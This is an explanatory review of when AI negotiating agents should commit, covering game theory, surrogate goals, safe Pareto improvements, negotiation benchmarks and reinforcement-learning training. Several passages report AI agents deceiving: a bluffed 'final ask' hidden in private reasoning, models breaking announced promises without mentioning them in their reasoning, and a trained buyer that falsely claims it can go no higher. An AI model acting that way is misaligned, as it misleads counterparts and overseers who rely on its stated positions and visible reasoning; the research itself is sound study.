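B gained about 15 points by not looking, and A lost nothing on average, because A's greedier demands when B looked often led B to ask for too much and ruin the deal. A players also showed no sign of resentment. They demanded more than half in only 5 of the 382 cases where B had chosen not to look.

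Even so, B players took a long time to learn this. Fewer than 40% chose not to look in the first round, but more than 85% did by the end. Those who had earned more by not looking were more likely to do it again, so they seem to have learned at least partly from experience.

In another version, A couldn't see whether B had chosen to look, so not looking had no influence on A's demand. B players who didn't look averaged 21.4 points, compared with 33.7 for those who did. Most B players chose to look from the start, whereas players in the main version had to learn not to. *Learning to Make Strategic Moves* (Poulsen, 2007), an earlier account of the same experiment, attributes this difference to a bias towards treating information as good.

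Some people find the idea more natural. In *Strategic commitment to forgo information*, Kandel, Mugerman and Winter (2025) let participants choose whether to find out which of two games they were about to play, and told each participant's partner about the choice. Participants recognised that giving up the information could make a partner more cooperative.

An agent shouldn't expect the same benefit when the two sides disagree about what is fair. In Copenhagen, both players could see that 50 was the natural demand. But if the buyer's agent believes 50 is fair and the seller's agent believes it deserves 60, choosing without looking produces the clash in Kokotajlo's example.

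### What applies to LLM agents

Parts of the argument already apply to LLM agents. They can give way quickly, as the informed sellers did in the car negotiation. Developers can also commit agents to a rule before the relevant facts are known, as with the earlier rule never to accept less than 60.

But LLM agents can rarely inspect each other. A seller's agent normally can't read the buyer's prompt, and the buyer's operator can change that prompt in seconds. Telling the buyer's agent to refuse anything less than 50 therefore has little effect on what the seller's agent demands. In most negotiations today, thinking about the opponent is useful, and an agent that refuses an offer of 20 on principle loses the 20 and gets nothing in return.

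The exception is an agent that opponents can rehearse against. If a purchasing agent runs on a public model, a supplier could pay for access to the same model, guess the prompt and test different demands. If the agent will negotiate with anyone, the supplier could open a few hundred negotiations under different names and see what it accepts. In the earlier example, refusing is the better policy if predictions are right more than 62.5% of the time and most suppliers adjust their demands in response. The designer of such an agent should set its limits before it meets a particular supplier, and shouldn't let the agent relax them just because that supplier claims it can't change its demand.

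The conditions that are missing now may be met later. *A high-level model of AI bargaining* (2026) suggests that advanced AIs might be able to make credible commitments that people can't. This could help them cooperate, but it could also make clashes worse if agents can bind themselves faster than others can check. *CLR's Safe Pareto Improvements Research Agenda* (2026), from the Center on Long-Term Risk, gives an example. Two AIs can each lock a successor into demanding 60% of some resource, but each needs time to verify what the other has done, so both may lock in the demand before either sees the other's. If each could verify the other's policy before fixing its own, an AI that saw a 60% demand could still accept 40%. But the other AI would then have a reason to bind itself first.

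## Choosing commitments that are conditional or can be undone

If two AIs each lock in a demand for 60 out of 100, their demands clash. One of them could prevent this by waiting, but it would probably end up with 40. They could instead attach a condition to the demand, keep a way out of it, or agree beforehand to make any clash less harmful.

### Adding a condition

Commitments can be one-sided or joint, and conditional or unconditional. If the buyer's agent binds itself to refuse anything less than 60, its commitment is one-sided and unconditional. If it makes an exception for a seller that has also bound itself, the commitment is one-sided and conditional. A contract between the two firms for an even split is a joint, unconditional commitment. If the contract instead ties the price to what an auditor finds about the seller's costs, the commitment is joint and conditional.

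Separate conditional promises can together form a joint commitment. For example, some American states have promised to give their electoral votes to the winner of the national popular vote, but only once enough other states have promised the same, so no state risks acting alone.

A condition can also prevent a clash. Suppose each agent submits its demand to a marketplace before seeing the other's. A conditional demand for 60 lapses if the other agent has submitted an incompatible demand, even if that demand also lapses. Each cell lists the buyer's payoff first.

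| | Seller stays flexible | Seller demands 60, with the condition | Seller demands 60, no condition |
|---|---|---|---|
| **Buyer stays flexible** | 50, 50 | 40, 60 | 40, 60 |
| **Buyer demands 60, with the condition** | 60, 40 | 50, 50 | 40, 60 |
| **Buyer demands 60, no condition** | 60, 40 | 60, 40 | 0, 0 |

Two agents that both make the conditional demand get 50 each, whereas they would get nothing if both made unconditional demands. In this table, the conditional demand is never worse than staying flexible.

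But an agent that expects its opponent to make a conditional demand gets 60 by making an unconditional one, and only 50 by making its own demand conditional too. The Center on Long-Term Risk thinks this could discourage AIs from using such conditions, because each may fear that opponents will demand more if they know its commitment will yield.

Dropping the condition gains 10 against a conditional demand and loses 40 against an unconditional one. If every opponent makes one of these two demands, dropping it has a positive expected gain whenever the opponent is less than 20% likely to make the unconditional one. The condition therefore protects well against accidental clashes but poorly against a determined opponent.

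A commitment to cooperate is harder to exploit if it applies only when the other side makes the same commitment. *Commitment Games with Conditional Information Disclosure* (DiGiovanni and Clifton, 2023) describes a known solution to the Prisoner's Dilemma, a game in which each player does better by defecting, although both prefer mutual cooperation to mutual defection. Each player submits a program that can read the other program's code. If each program cooperates only with an exact copy of itself, neither player can gain by submitting a different one.

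### What conditional commitments require

A program that cooperates only with exact copies of itself won't cooperate with a program that behaves identically but contains one extra space. A more tolerant program can simulate its opponent and do whatever the opponent would do to it. Two such programs would simulate each other forever, so each has a small chance of cooperating without simulating the other. DiGiovanni and Clifton extend this method to games with private information. If the chance is 1%, a cheating opponent can gain at most about 2% of the largest payoff in the game.

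Each side must also be able to check that the code it reads controls the other agent, because an operator could show a supplier one program and run another. Checking is harder when the commitment is encoded in a neural network's parameters. If developers haven't agreed on a common format, their agents may be unable to read each other's commitments at all.

Disclosure can expose weaknesses. In one of DiGiovanni and Clifton's examples, a country could avoid a war by letting inspectors confirm that its army is strong, but the inspectors would also learn where its defences are weak, so it may refuse, and the war goes ahead. The country can address this by making disclosure conditional too, revealing its strength only to an opponent whose own commitment rules out attacking the weak point. DiGiovanni and Clifton proved that conditional disclosure makes efficient outcomes possible in equilibrium,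 but they wrote in 2023 that neither human institutions nor AI systems were transparent enough to do it.

### Binding now and thinking later

An ordinary contract is enough to make some commitments conditional. In the earlier 20-or-60 example, the buyer's agent gained 40 on average by committing at once and 60 by learning the seller's cost first. It could instead commit now to pay 60 if an independent audit confirms the higher cost, and 20 otherwise. It would then gain 60 on average, minus its share of the audit fee, without giving the seller time to commit first.

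A right to withdraw for a fee is much less useful. Suppose the agent binds itself to paying 20 but can withdraw for a fee of 10. A low-cost seller can now refuse, just as a high-cost seller would. The agent can't tell them apart, so it pays the 10 and offers 60, which leaves it with 30. It would have done better to offer 60 at the start. An exit should depend on evidence that the other side can't fake, rather than on a refusal.

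The agent can also pay the other side to commit to keeping an offer open while the agent searches for a better one. Suppose the agent has an offer worth 40 and estimates that another hour's search has a 30% chance of finding a deal worth 70. If the other side keeps the offer open for that hour, the agent's expected value rises from 40 to 49, so it should pay up to 9 for the extra time.

### Threats against a harmless target

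A safe Pareto improvement is a change to how agents bargain that leaves every party at least as well off, whatever strategies they would otherwise have used. The best-known example is the *surrogate goal*. Caspar Oesterheld proposed it in unpublished work in 2016, according to the Center on Long-Term Risk's *Surrogate goals and safe Pareto improvements*. Tobias Baumann named it the following year. His *Using surrogate goals to deflect threats* compares it to a honeypot, a decoy that draws attacks away from the real target.

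Suppose Alice tells Bob's AI agent that she will spend $100 on negative advertising unless Bob leaves the local market. The advertising would cost Bob $500, leaving would cost him $300, and his agent gives in to such threats 70% of the time. Bob loses an average of $360 per threat.

Bob now makes his agent care as much about Alice burning $100 of her own money as about her spending it on the advertising. Alice can threaten to burn the money instead, and the agent still gives in 70% of the time. Alice does as well as before, because she gets her way just as often and wastes the same $100 when she doesn't. But carrying out the threat no longer hurts Bob, so his average loss falls to $210.

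The agent has to be equally likely to give in to either threat. If it gave in to money-burning only 20% of the time, Alice would go back to the advertising. If it gave in 90% of the time, she would have a reason to make more threats. Even equal responses give her no reason to switch to the harmless threat, so Bob might make his agent slightly more likely to give in to it. Alice also has to believe that the agent has the new goal. Baumann notes in *Challenges to implementing surrogate goals* that the two sides may not know exactly how attractive each threat is to the other, which makes the balance hard to set.

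### Agreeing before the parties agree on what is fair

In Chicken, each side may expect the other to give way. If both expect to get 80, no division of 100 will satisfy them both. A safe Pareto improvement avoids this problem because it doesn't choose a division. It only reduces the damage from a clash, so whoever would have won still wins.

In the earlier example, two agents' commitments held 80% of the time, and each agent lost 50 in a collision, perhaps because it cancelled its other contracts. Each attempted to commit 62.5% of the time and averaged 25. If they agree to keep those contracts whatever happens and still attempt to commit 62.5% of the time, each averages 37.5. But if they respond to the smaller loss from a collision, both will attempt to commit every time, and the average will drop to 18, which is less than they made without the agreement.

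The Center on Long-Term Risk has two candidate tests for this. *Participation independence* requires an agent to make the same demand as it would if the other side had refused to take part. *Foreknowledge independence* requires it to make the same demand as it would if it had known about that refusal before choosing. An agent that demands 60 from everyone, but would have demanded 50 if it had expected no safety agreement, passes only the first test. The Center isn't sure whether the second, stricter test is necessary.

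An early commitment can rule out a later agreement on a milder outcome. A buyer's agent can't accept one, for example, if it has irrevocably bound itself to cancel every contract after a clash. The order of commitments also matters for surrogate goals. If Bob gives his agent the surrogate goal before its demands are fixed, the agent sets them with something to lose from threats. If Bob fixes the demands first, knowing that threats will soon be harmless to him, he may demand too much, and Alice may refuse to cooperate.

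### Surrogate goals in language models

In *Implementing surrogate goals for safer bargaining in LLM-based agents*, Oesterheld, Riché and colleagues (2026) tested whether LLMs could respond equally to ordinary threats and threats to burn money. They wrote 101 scenarios with GPT-4's help, each with an ordinary threat, an equally expensive threat to burn money, and a pointless threat, such as spending the money on pineapple pizzas. They sampled 20 answers per scenario and compared how often a model gave in to the ordinary threat before the change intended to make it treat the two equally with how often it gave in to the money-burning threat afterward.

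The simplest method was a prompt explaining surrogate goals. Another was fine-tuning GPT-3.5 to answer money-burning threats as it would ordinary ones. A third was a three-step procedure in which a model checks for a surrogate threat, rewrites it as the ordinary threat, and then answers the rewritten version in a fresh context. The model that decides isn't given the original threat, so it can't reason that burning money would do no harm. A variant used a fine-tuned model for the rewriting step.

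Fine-tuning matched the original responses best, with the three-step procedure close behind and the simple prompt far worse. But as a side effect, fine-tuning also shifted the model's choices by about 9 percentage points in 1,216 situations where money might burn for reasons unrelated to threats, compared with 1 to 5 points for the three-step procedure. The simple prompt shifted them by a little over 5 points when models reasoned in writing, and by more than 10 when they didn't. The simple prompt also lowered Claude 3 Opus's benchmark scores, apparently because the model refused more questions. Oesterheld and colleagues favour the three-step procedure overall, although GPT-3.5 often refused to do the rewriting and produced usable results in only 55 scenarios.

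These models are now old, and stronger ones may follow the simple prompt better. More importantly, nobody played Alice, so the experiment shows that an agent can treat two threats alike, but not that an opponent would believe this and choose the harmless one. The agents could also only give in or refuse. A real negotiator could make a counteroffer, and it isn't obvious what the equivalent counteroffer to a surrogate threat would be.

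### Promises that others can check afterwards

Surrogate goals require Alice to trust something inside Bob's agent. *Promises Made, Promises Kept* (Sauerberg and Oesterheld, 2025) studies commitments that others can verify just by watching what the parties do, so courts or reputations can enforce them. The simplest is a promise not to take certain actions.

A more flexible method is the *token game*. The parties write their moves on paper, reveal them at the same time, and then carry out the real actions they had agreed on for that combination of moves. In one example, two countries dispute a newly navigable seaway, and each can assert its claim by announcement or by sending its navy.

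| How the countries claim | Payoffs by default | Payoffs with the token game |
|---|---|---|
| Both announce | 2, 2 | 3.2, 3.2 |
| One sends its navy, the other announces | 5, 0 | 5, 2 |
| Both send their navies | −10, −10 | −4, −4 |

The extra value comes from arrangements that neither country would choose alone, such as letting one of them control the whole seaway. Every new payoff is 0.6 times the old one plus 2, so each country faces the same strategic choice as before and should play the same way. (The paper lists −5.5 for two navies, which doesn't fit this formula.) Neither country ends up worse off, whatever they would have done in the original game. This assumes that they would play both games the same way, but people might take more risks once war is less harmful.

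### How many disputes allow it

Token games can't improve the basic Chicken table, because every outcome except a clash already shares out the full 100. Sauerberg and Oesterheld (2026), in *Expanding and Evaluating the Applicability of Safe Pareto Improvements*, suggest that the agents first sell a security to an outsider. They agree that if both demand 80 in the token game, they will trade anyway and give the whole 100 to the security's holder. In the equilibrium where each demands 80 with 60% probability, both do so 36% of the time, so the security is worth 36. Each agent gets 18 from the sale plus the 32 it would have averaged anyway, for a total of 50.

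The agents must not learn the price before they play, and they must not make other commitments before the sale. The outsider would also have to trust them not to settle secretly afterwards, which makes the scheme hard to imagine in ordinary purchasing.

To see how often less exotic methods work, Sauerberg and Oesterheld generated 350,000 two-player games with random payoffs.

| Method | Share of games with a safe Pareto improvement |
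|---|---|
| Giving the agents different goals | 6.4% |
| Agreeing on a single outcome | 7.5% |
| Token game | 9.0% |
| Token game in which players can also destroy value | 10.6% |
| Token game with payments between players | 46.3% |

The last figure is less impressive than it looks, because in 71% of those cases only one player can gain, so the other has no reason to sign. In another 18%, both can gain but prefer different improvements, which gives them something new to bargain over. Random games are also a poor guide to real negotiations. Payments are likely to help most when a contract has several terms and some combinations create more value than others.

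### Keeping the option open

The Center on Long-Term Risk expects advanced AIs to use safe Pareto improvements by default, but worries that they or their developers could rule them out by mistake. For example, a developer might, as a precaution, forbid an AI to change its goals without human approval. The AI then couldn't adopt a surrogate goal if a conflict had left nobody to approve it. The Center plans to look for such mistakes, test whether models endorse hasty commitments, and persuade AI companies to avoid them where this is easy.

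Its agenda lists several weak points. The existing proof that agents would each choose to take part assumes that they commit simultaneously, can verify how the other would have acted in different circumstances, and don't expect those who opt out to bargain harder against them. Results from today's models may not carry over to later ones. Training AIs to be wary of commitments could also delay the commitments that make conflict safer. If moving second weakens the incentive to take part, waiting could remove the option.

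### Comparing the types of commitment

| Commitment | What it secures | What it costs | Room for later thinking |
|---|---|---|---|
| Irrevocable demand | A large share from a flexible opponent | The deal, if the other side is also bound or can't afford the demand | None that can change the demand |
| Demand with an exit fee | A smaller advantage, since the opponent may hold out | The fee | Plenty, but the opponent can exploit it |
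| Demand that lapses in a clash | Protection from accidental impasse | A smaller share against an unconditional demand | Only after a clash |
| Demand tied to an audit | A price that fits the facts | The audit and the seller's cooperation | Until the audit, on that one question |
| Promise that requires a match | Cooperation between agents that can read each other | Disclosure, and lost deals with agents that don't match | Little, unless the promise allows for it |
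| Paid option on an offer | The current offer as a minimum | The price of the option | Until the option expires |
| Safe Pareto improvement | Less damage from conflict | Verification, and agreement on which improvement to use | The division of the surplus stays open |

An agent can combine several of these approaches, but it should arrange any safe Pareto improvement before it makes a binding demand. A purchasing agent can already use audits and paid options under ordinary contracts. But promises that depend on reading another agent's code won't be practical until there are better ways to verify that code.

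## Testing whether an agent commits too soon

A transcript records when an agent accepted an offer or called a demand final, but not what would have happened if the agent had waited. To judge the timing, a tester needs to either rerun the same situation with a later commitment or use an opponent whose limit the tester knows.

### Measuring the loss from each error

To test whether an agent accepts offers too soon, the tester can count how often it takes the first tolerable offer, then calculate what it gives up by doing so. Suppose a buyer's agent will receive offers from three sellers, one per round. Each offer is equally likely to be worth 20, 50 or 80 to the buyer and stays open until the end. The discount factor is 0.9.

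| Rule | Accepts in round one | Average payoff |
|---|---|---|
| Take the first offer | 100% | 50 |
| Wait for all three and take the best | 0% | 56.7 |
| Take 80 as soon as it appears, otherwise wait | 33% | 63.4 |

The last rule is the best available. Compared with it, an agent that always takes the first offer loses 13.4 per negotiation, about a fifth of what it could have earned. Even the best rule accepts a third of first offers, so counting how many an agent accepts is little help in judging whether it commits too soon unless we also measure how much it loses. Always taking the first offer would be right only if payoffs lost at least 60% of their value each round. If each offer lapsed when the next one arrived, the best possible average payoff would still be 61.7.

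For demands, the tester needs to know how often the agent declares a final position, how often it keeps to it, and how many feasible deals it loses. To count final positions, the tester can use the definition in *Commitment To Cooperation With Self-Negotiated Contracts* (2026), which treats an offer as an ultimatum if an LLM agent presents it as final or threatens to withdraw cooperation. The paper codes step-by-step concessions separately, so an agent that issues an ultimatum and then concedes would be counted under both.

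The tester then has to weigh the lost deals against the better terms. By the earlier calculation, demanding 80 beats an even split only if the demand succeeds more than 62.5% of the time.

### How readily agents take the first offer

Bansal, Hua and colleagues (2025), in *Magentic Marketplace*, built a simulated market in which customers' LLM agents search for businesses, exchange messages with the businesses' agents and pay for an order. The customers wanted particular dishes from a Mexican restaurant or jobs from a contractor, plus extras such as parking. Their agents had instructions to find the business that met every requirement at the lowest price.

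The agents took the first proposal they received 60% to 100% of the time and rarely took the third. Bansal and colleagues put the advantage of responding first at 10- to 30-fold. In some conditions, GPT-4o and Claude Sonnet 4.5 took the first proposal every time. GPT-4.1 accepted later proposals more often than the other models, but in the contractor market it still took the first 60% of the time and the third 13.3%.

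An agent loses nothing by taking the first of several equally good offers, so these rates don't measure a loss. But when a search returned 100 businesses instead of three, customers' total gain fell by 4.3% with GPT-4o and by 65.4% with Claude Sonnet 4, which suggests that there was a loss. Bansal and colleagues suspect that agents with more options contact more unsuitable businesses, receive poor proposals early and accept them.

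Newer models have replaced these, and most seem to have little bias towards the first option in a list. In *PriceBench*, Kireyev (2026) had 28 models choose between hotels, showing each choice twice with the order reversed. Only five models, all with 8 billion parameters or fewer, consistently picked the first option (88% to 100% of the time). But the models saw all the options at once, so the test can't show whether they would wait for an offer that hadn't arrived. In Magentic Marketplace, the strongest models showed little preference for the first business in a list of search results but still favoured the first proposal they received.

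*CAVEAT* (Li, Epperson and colleagues, 2026) provides a better test of stopping. Agents shopped in simulated online stores where exactly one product was best for the customer. The largest stores had 2,112 products on 88 pages of results. GPT-5.6-Sol with high reasoning effort bought the best product 90% of the time when the store favoured none, but failed in all 50 attempts when the store promoted some products and buried others. In each failed attempt, it stopped on the first page and bought something acceptable. It may not have searched any deeper in the neutral store, where the best product was probably easier to find.

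In smaller stores with about 70 products, raising GPT-5.6-Sol's reasoning effort from low to high increased its success rate from 51.7% to 90.0%.

The agents in these stores were shopping rather than bargaining, since prices were fixed and no rival could take the product. But an opponent in a negotiation, like a store, controls what an agent sees first. In one version, stores showed a basic price in the search results and revealed the price of the required configuration only on the product's page. GPT-5.6-Terra, a smaller model, made 35 wrong purchases in 60 attempts, all of the product with the delayed price. A supplier that mentions its delivery fee last could exploit the same weakness.

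Sellers' agents can also stop looking for a better buyer too early. In *Strategic Bargaining in Multi-Buyer Markets* (2026), an untrained selling agent pursued the buyer with a slightly higher opening bid and never approached another buyer with a much larger budget.

### What a high deal rate hides

An agent that accepts too soon closes nearly every deal, so its deal rate looks excellent. In *Diagnosing LLM Negotiation Agents Beyond Deal Rate*, Zhang, Zhang and colleagues (2026) present TERMS-Bench, a benchmark designed to measure more than deal rate. Each agent bargains over a price with a simulated opponent whose limit, urgency and bargaining style are hidden. Fixed rules with some randomness choose the opponent's moves, and an LLM only puts them into words. The tester knows the opponent's limit, so they can calculate how much of the surplus the agent won.

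Thirteen models each played the same 1,800 negotiations, two thirds of which had a feasible deal. The table shows four of the models and a simple program that concedes 30% of the remaining distance to its limit with every offer.

| Agent | Feasible deals closed | Share of surplus in closed deals | Share of surplus overall |
|---|---|---|---|
| Claude Opus 4.6 | 99.3% | 69.9% | 69.4% |
| GLM-5.1 | 95.1% | 72.1% | 68.6% |
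| GPT-5.5 | 99.2% | 61.1% | 60.6% |
| Doubao-Seed-2.0-Pro | 99.9% | 52.3% | 52.2% |
| Fixed concessions of 30% | 99.9% | 38.7% | 38.7% |

Doubao had the highest deal rate of the 13 models and the second-lowest share of the surplus. Claude Opus 4.6 could have lost a quarter of its deals and still done as well as Doubao.

An agent may get a low share because it opened with timid offers, rather than because it accepted too soon. TERMS-Bench helps separate these causes by recording the agent's offers in each round and how often the agent, rather than the opponent, closes the deal. Zhang and colleagues sort the models into five styles, including "accepter" and "anchor-and-hold". No model changed style across the six kinds of opponent, so a tester can probably identify an agent's style without trying it against every opponent it might meet.

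Over ten rounds of bargaining, every leading model's errors in estimating its opponent stayed flat or grew. Giving Claude Opus 4.7 the exact odds of each type of opponent closed only 1% of the gap between its results and those of the best possible strategy. Telling such an agent to keep talking may therefore delay its commitment without helping it learn about its opponent.

In the remaining 600 negotiations, no deal was feasible. Twelve of the 13 models never agreed to a deal in these cases, and the other did so about once. By contrast, the weakest models in Liang and Xu's study often accepted contracts that lost money. Leading models, at least, are now more at risk of accepting a poor deal than a ruinous one.

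Having many proposals rejected isn't necessarily a fault either. *Strategic Tradeoffs Between Humans and AI in Multi-Agent Bargaining* (2026) compared 216 people, several LLMs and purpose-built statistical agents in the same trading games. The statistical agents earned the most, even though other players often rejected their aggressive proposals, while the LLMs played conservatively.

Neither TERMS-Bench's main score nor a deal rate measures the harm caused by delay. Liang and Xu's agents reached agreement in 98.9% of negotiations despite their harmful delays. A tester who looked only for early acceptance would miss those delays.

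### Whether a final demand is final

When an LLM agent calls a demand final, the statement may be sincere, a bluff or backed by enforcement. A sincere agent intends to keep to the demand but can still change its mind. A bluffing agent already plans to accept less. Only an enforced demand is a commitment in the earlier sense, because code, a contract or a penalty binds the agent even if it later reconsiders.

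*Your Agent Acts Differently When You're Around* (2026) includes a transcript in which two agents are dividing $100 and one of them bluffs. It called $43 its "final ask" while planning in its private reasoning to fall back to $41. The other agent had permission to concede only $42, so it asked its user whether to accept $43. One of its reasons was that the bluffing agent had already backed out of deals at $40 and $41 and might do so again. The bluffer's record of broken agreements seems to have helped it, because it made closing quickly look safer.

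Shi, Zhang and colleagues (2026), in *Cheap Talk, Empty Promise*, measured how often models break promises. They told nine models that they had publicly announced a particular move in a game, such as volunteering for a task that someone had to do, and then let them choose a move in private. The models broke these promises 56.6% of the time on average, ranging from 29% for Qwen3-30B to 68% for Gemini 3 Flash. They did so in 73% of cases where it would benefit them without hurting the group, and in 38% of cases where the group would lose.

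Most models rarely mentioned a promise in their reasoning when they broke it. A tester who searches an agent's reasoning for planned bluffs will therefore miss many of the demands it later abandons.

The 56.6% figure is weak evidence of how an agent would treat its own final demand. Shi and colleagues wrote the announcements themselves, attached no penalty to breaking them, and told the models to maximise their payout in a game played once. Economists would expect a selfish player to ignore a promise under those conditions. Keeping to a final demand is also a different test, because it can mean refusing money the agent has been offered.

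A more direct test is to refuse the agent's final demand, offer it somewhat less, and record how often it stands firm. Suppose an agent makes a final demand for 80 out of 100 and keeps to it with probability h, but otherwise settles for an even split. An opponent can take 20 at once or refuse and average 50 × (1 − h), ignoring delay, so refusing is better when h is below 60%. If final demands held only as often as the promises did, 43% of the time, the opponent would refuse and each side would average about 28, while the agent would have got 50 if it had never made the demand.

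The same figure, measured on likely opponents, gives the reliability q in the earlier formula for whether to attempt a commitment.

Enforcement needs a separate check because it shouldn't depend on the model. The tester can send the system an acceptance of an offer below the agent's floor, as if the model had written it, and see whether the code blocks it.

### Looking for early settling inside the model

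An agent may settle on a course of action well before it announces one. In *When Agents Commit Too Soon*, Mehta and Datta (2026) looked for this in a model's hidden states, the long lists of numbers it computes internally as it writes. They gave Llama-3.1-70B, an open model from Meta, 100 questions to research with search tools and ran each question ten times with some randomness. They compared the hidden states of the ten runs at the fourth step. If the hidden states are nearly identical when the runs could still diverge, the model has probably settled on a course.

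Runs that were more alike at step four varied less in overall length, with a correlation of −0.35. The pattern recurred in two other models and on a second set of questions. Using only three partial runs per question, a monitor could identify the more stable of two questions 81% of the time, although this test apparently left out questions of moderate stability.

These results don't show that settling early did harm. Runs that had retrieved similar text also had similar hidden states, and the link between hidden-state similarity and behaviour almost disappeared once Mehta and Datta controlled for the text. There was no link on hard questions, where a warning would be most useful. The hidden states looked about as similar when the model was consistently wrong as when it was right. Telling the model to commit to a strategy made its behaviour steadier than a filler prompt of the same length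 did, but did not significantly affect its accuracy.

The method is harder to apply to bargaining because the value of a demand depends on how the opponent reacts, whereas a research question has a fixed answer. Ten runs of a negotiator may look alike because the opponent made the same offer each time, or because the agent is following a sound policy, as its designer intended. An agent that has settled internally can also still accept a different deal. The method might help a designer with access to a model's hidden states choose which moments to examine, but it can't replace comparing payoffs.

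### A suggested replay test

A designer could combine these ideas in the following procedure, which is a suggestion and not an established method.

1. Log every binding step, including acceptances, final demands and limits enforced by code. Record the offers available, the time elapsed and what the agent knew.
2. Save the state of the negotiation just before each step. Restart from there many times, letting the agent act as before in some runs. In others, give it more time to think, or block the step until another offer has arrived.
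3. Discount the payoffs by the real cost of the delay and compare the averages.
4. Repeat the test against soft, firm and equally trained opponents.

Suppose the buyer's agent accepts an offer worth 40. The tester replays the negotiation 100 times, blocking the acceptance for one round each time. The offer improves to 55 in 60 replays, stays at 40 in 30 and disappears in 10, for an average of 45 if a lost offer counts as 0. With a discount factor of 0.9, waiting is worth 40.5, so the agent gave up only 0.5 by accepting. With a discount factor of 0.98, it gave up about 4.

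The opponents have to differ because each can hide a different mistake.

| Opponent | Accepting early | Demanding 80 early |
|---|---|---|
| Soft: accepts any price that covers its costs | Gives up a lot | Looks brilliant |
| Firm: an enforced demand for 80 | Looks sensible, since 20 is all the agent can get | Loses the deal |
| Equally trained: a copy of the agent | Can look harmless if both copies settle near 50 | Loses the deal when both copies do it |

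The designer should weight the results by how often the agent is likely to meet each kind of opponent. The opponents also need to be simulated, as in TERMS-Bench, because a person can't return to an earlier point in a negotiation and forget what happened next.

Small differences take many replays to detect. If payoffs have a standard deviation of 30, a tester needs roughly 560 replays of each version to have an 80% chance of detecting a difference of 5 in average payoff. Giving the opponent the same random draws against both versions should reduce that number.

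Extra time and better use of time also need separate tests. In the largest CAVEAT stores, a prompt telling GPT-5.6-Sol to search widely and verify before buying raised its success only from 0% to 13.3%. Li and colleagues got 66.7% by giving the model a tool it could call before buying to justify, from the evidence, that its search was complete. A replay that only adds thinking time could therefore make an early commitment look harmless when a proper check would have changed it.

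Finally, the tester should replay some moments when the agent chose to wait and make it accept the best offer available instead. A test that covers only the moments when the agent committed can find commitments that came too soon, but not those that came too late.

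## Training an agent to commit at the right time

If a replay test shows that an agent accepts offers too soon, its designer can rewrite the prompt or train the model. The usual training method is reinforcement learning. The agent plays thousands of negotiations, a program gives each result a score called the *reward*, and training makes the choices that led to high rewards more likely.

Most of the studies below compare several attempts at the same task. Suppose a buyer's agent plays one negotiation eight times. It accepts the opening price six times, gaining 20 each time, and refuses twice, eventually gaining 60 each time. Refusing earned more than the average of 30, so training makes it more likely. If the agent had accepted all eight times, every attempt would have matched the average and it would have learned nothing, even though refusing would have earned more.

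The opponent also affects what the agent learns. A *fixed opponent* stays the same throughout training, so the agent can learn its weaknesses. In *self-play*, the agent faces copies of itself, which change as it does. In the Chicken table, a binding demand for 80 earns 80 against a flexible seller, so an agent trained against a seller that always stays flexible will learn to make that demand every time. In self-play, two copies that both do this can't both profit from it.

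### Learning to make joint commitments

In *Learning to Negotiate via Voluntary Commitment*, Zhu, Subramanian and colleagues (2025) trained agents in what they call *Markov Commitment Games*, which include an explicit binding move. In each round, every agent proposes an action for itself. The agents then see all the proposals and decide separately whether to commit to the combined plan. If everyone commits, the environment makes them carry it out. If anyone refuses, nobody is bound and each agent acts freely.

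Each agent learns what to propose, when to commit and what to do if the plan falls through. It also works out how changing its proposal would affect the others' willingness to commit, and how that would affect its own reward, whereas an ordinary learner treats the other agents as part of its surroundings. The agent can see the others' decision rules during training or estimate them from their behaviour. An optional penalty discourages proposals that would leave any agent worse off than acting alone.

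The simplest test was the Prisoner's Dilemma, where each player is tempted to defect. The agents learned to propose cooperation and commit to it, and to defect whenever the commitment failed. Agents trained independently with a standard algorithm ended up defecting, as did agents that could sign contracts to pay each other. Agents with a mediator that tried to maximise everyone's total reward came closest to matching the new method's results.

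The method also worked in a repeated game in which one player could gain 2 in a round only if the other lost 1. When Zhu and colleagues let the agents commit to several rounds at once, the agents learned to take turns, so each gained a net 1 every two rounds instead of nothing. In a game where players contribute to a shared fund, the agents agreed to more than 99% of joint proposals, even with ten players.

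These games have no commitment race. A proposal binds nobody until everyone agrees, so an agent gains nothing by moving first. An agent that refuses can try again in the next round, and everyone can already see the state of the game, so waiting reveals nothing more about it. The agents learned to use a joint commitment, but they had no reason to learn when to delay a one-sided commitment.

### A buyer that learned not to give in

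Training for LLM negotiators has focused on getting better terms. In *Instructing LLMs to Negotiate using Reinforcement Learning with Verifiable Rewards*, Liu, Chen and colleagues (2026) trained a buyer to haggle over 802 products from Amazon price records. The buyer was a 30-billion-parameter version of Qwen3. The seller was a copy of the same model without the negotiation training, and a program stopped it from selling below cost. Neither side knew the other's limit, and the buyer could send at most six messages.

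If the buyer has a budget of B, the seller has a cost of C and they agree on a price of P, the reward is

R = (B − P) / |B − C|.

The buyer earns a reward of 1 for buying at the seller's cost, and 0 for paying its whole budget or for a failed negotiation. If it offers more than its budget or breaks the message format, the talks end with a reward of −1. When the budget is lower than the seller's cost, every deal has a negative reward, so the buyer's best option is to walk away.

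One of the test products was a cologne with a list price of $70. The buyer had a budget of $56, and the seller's cost was about $23. The untrained buyer opened at $50, the seller asked for $60, and the buyer went straight to $56 in its second message, which left it with a reward of zero. The trained buyer opened at $10, moved to $25 and then $30, and told the seller it could go no higher. It got the cologne for $30 and earned a reward of 0.79.

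The trained buyer could in fact have gone much higher. Nothing bound it to $30, so what it had learned was to sound committed.

The buyer's progress was uneven. Each training iteration consisted of 512 negotiations. During the first 12 iterations, the buyer learned that lower opening offers led to lower prices, and its offers fell sharply. Between iterations 12 and 20, its offers were so low that the seller kept refusing them. Negotiations became long, agreements were rarer than at any other stage, and the average reward stalled because the many failures cancelled out a few excellent deals.

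From iteration 20 to 30, the buyer raised its opening offers slightly and the agreement rate recovered. It then lowered its offers again, but this time about 90% of talks still succeeded. Liu and colleagues attribute this to better persuasion over longer conversations, although better-timed concessions could also explain it. A developer who had stopped training at iteration 16 would have had an agent prone to deadlock.

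Training raised the buyer model's average reward from 0.013 to 0.766 on 128 products that weren't in its training data. GPT-5.4 with high reasoning effort averaged 0.402 in the same role. Training also nearly eliminated offers above the budget, which the untrained model had made in about 10% of negotiations.

### A seller that learned to wait

In *Strategic Bargaining in Multi-Buyer Markets*, most of the same researchers then trained a seller with one item and three possible buyers, each in a private conversation. The seller could send seven messages in total and no more than three to any buyer, so it couldn't bargain at length with all of them. One buyer could afford 40–55% of the list price, another 65–80%, and the richest 100–115%. All three had to open with similarly low offers, which revealed little about their budgets.

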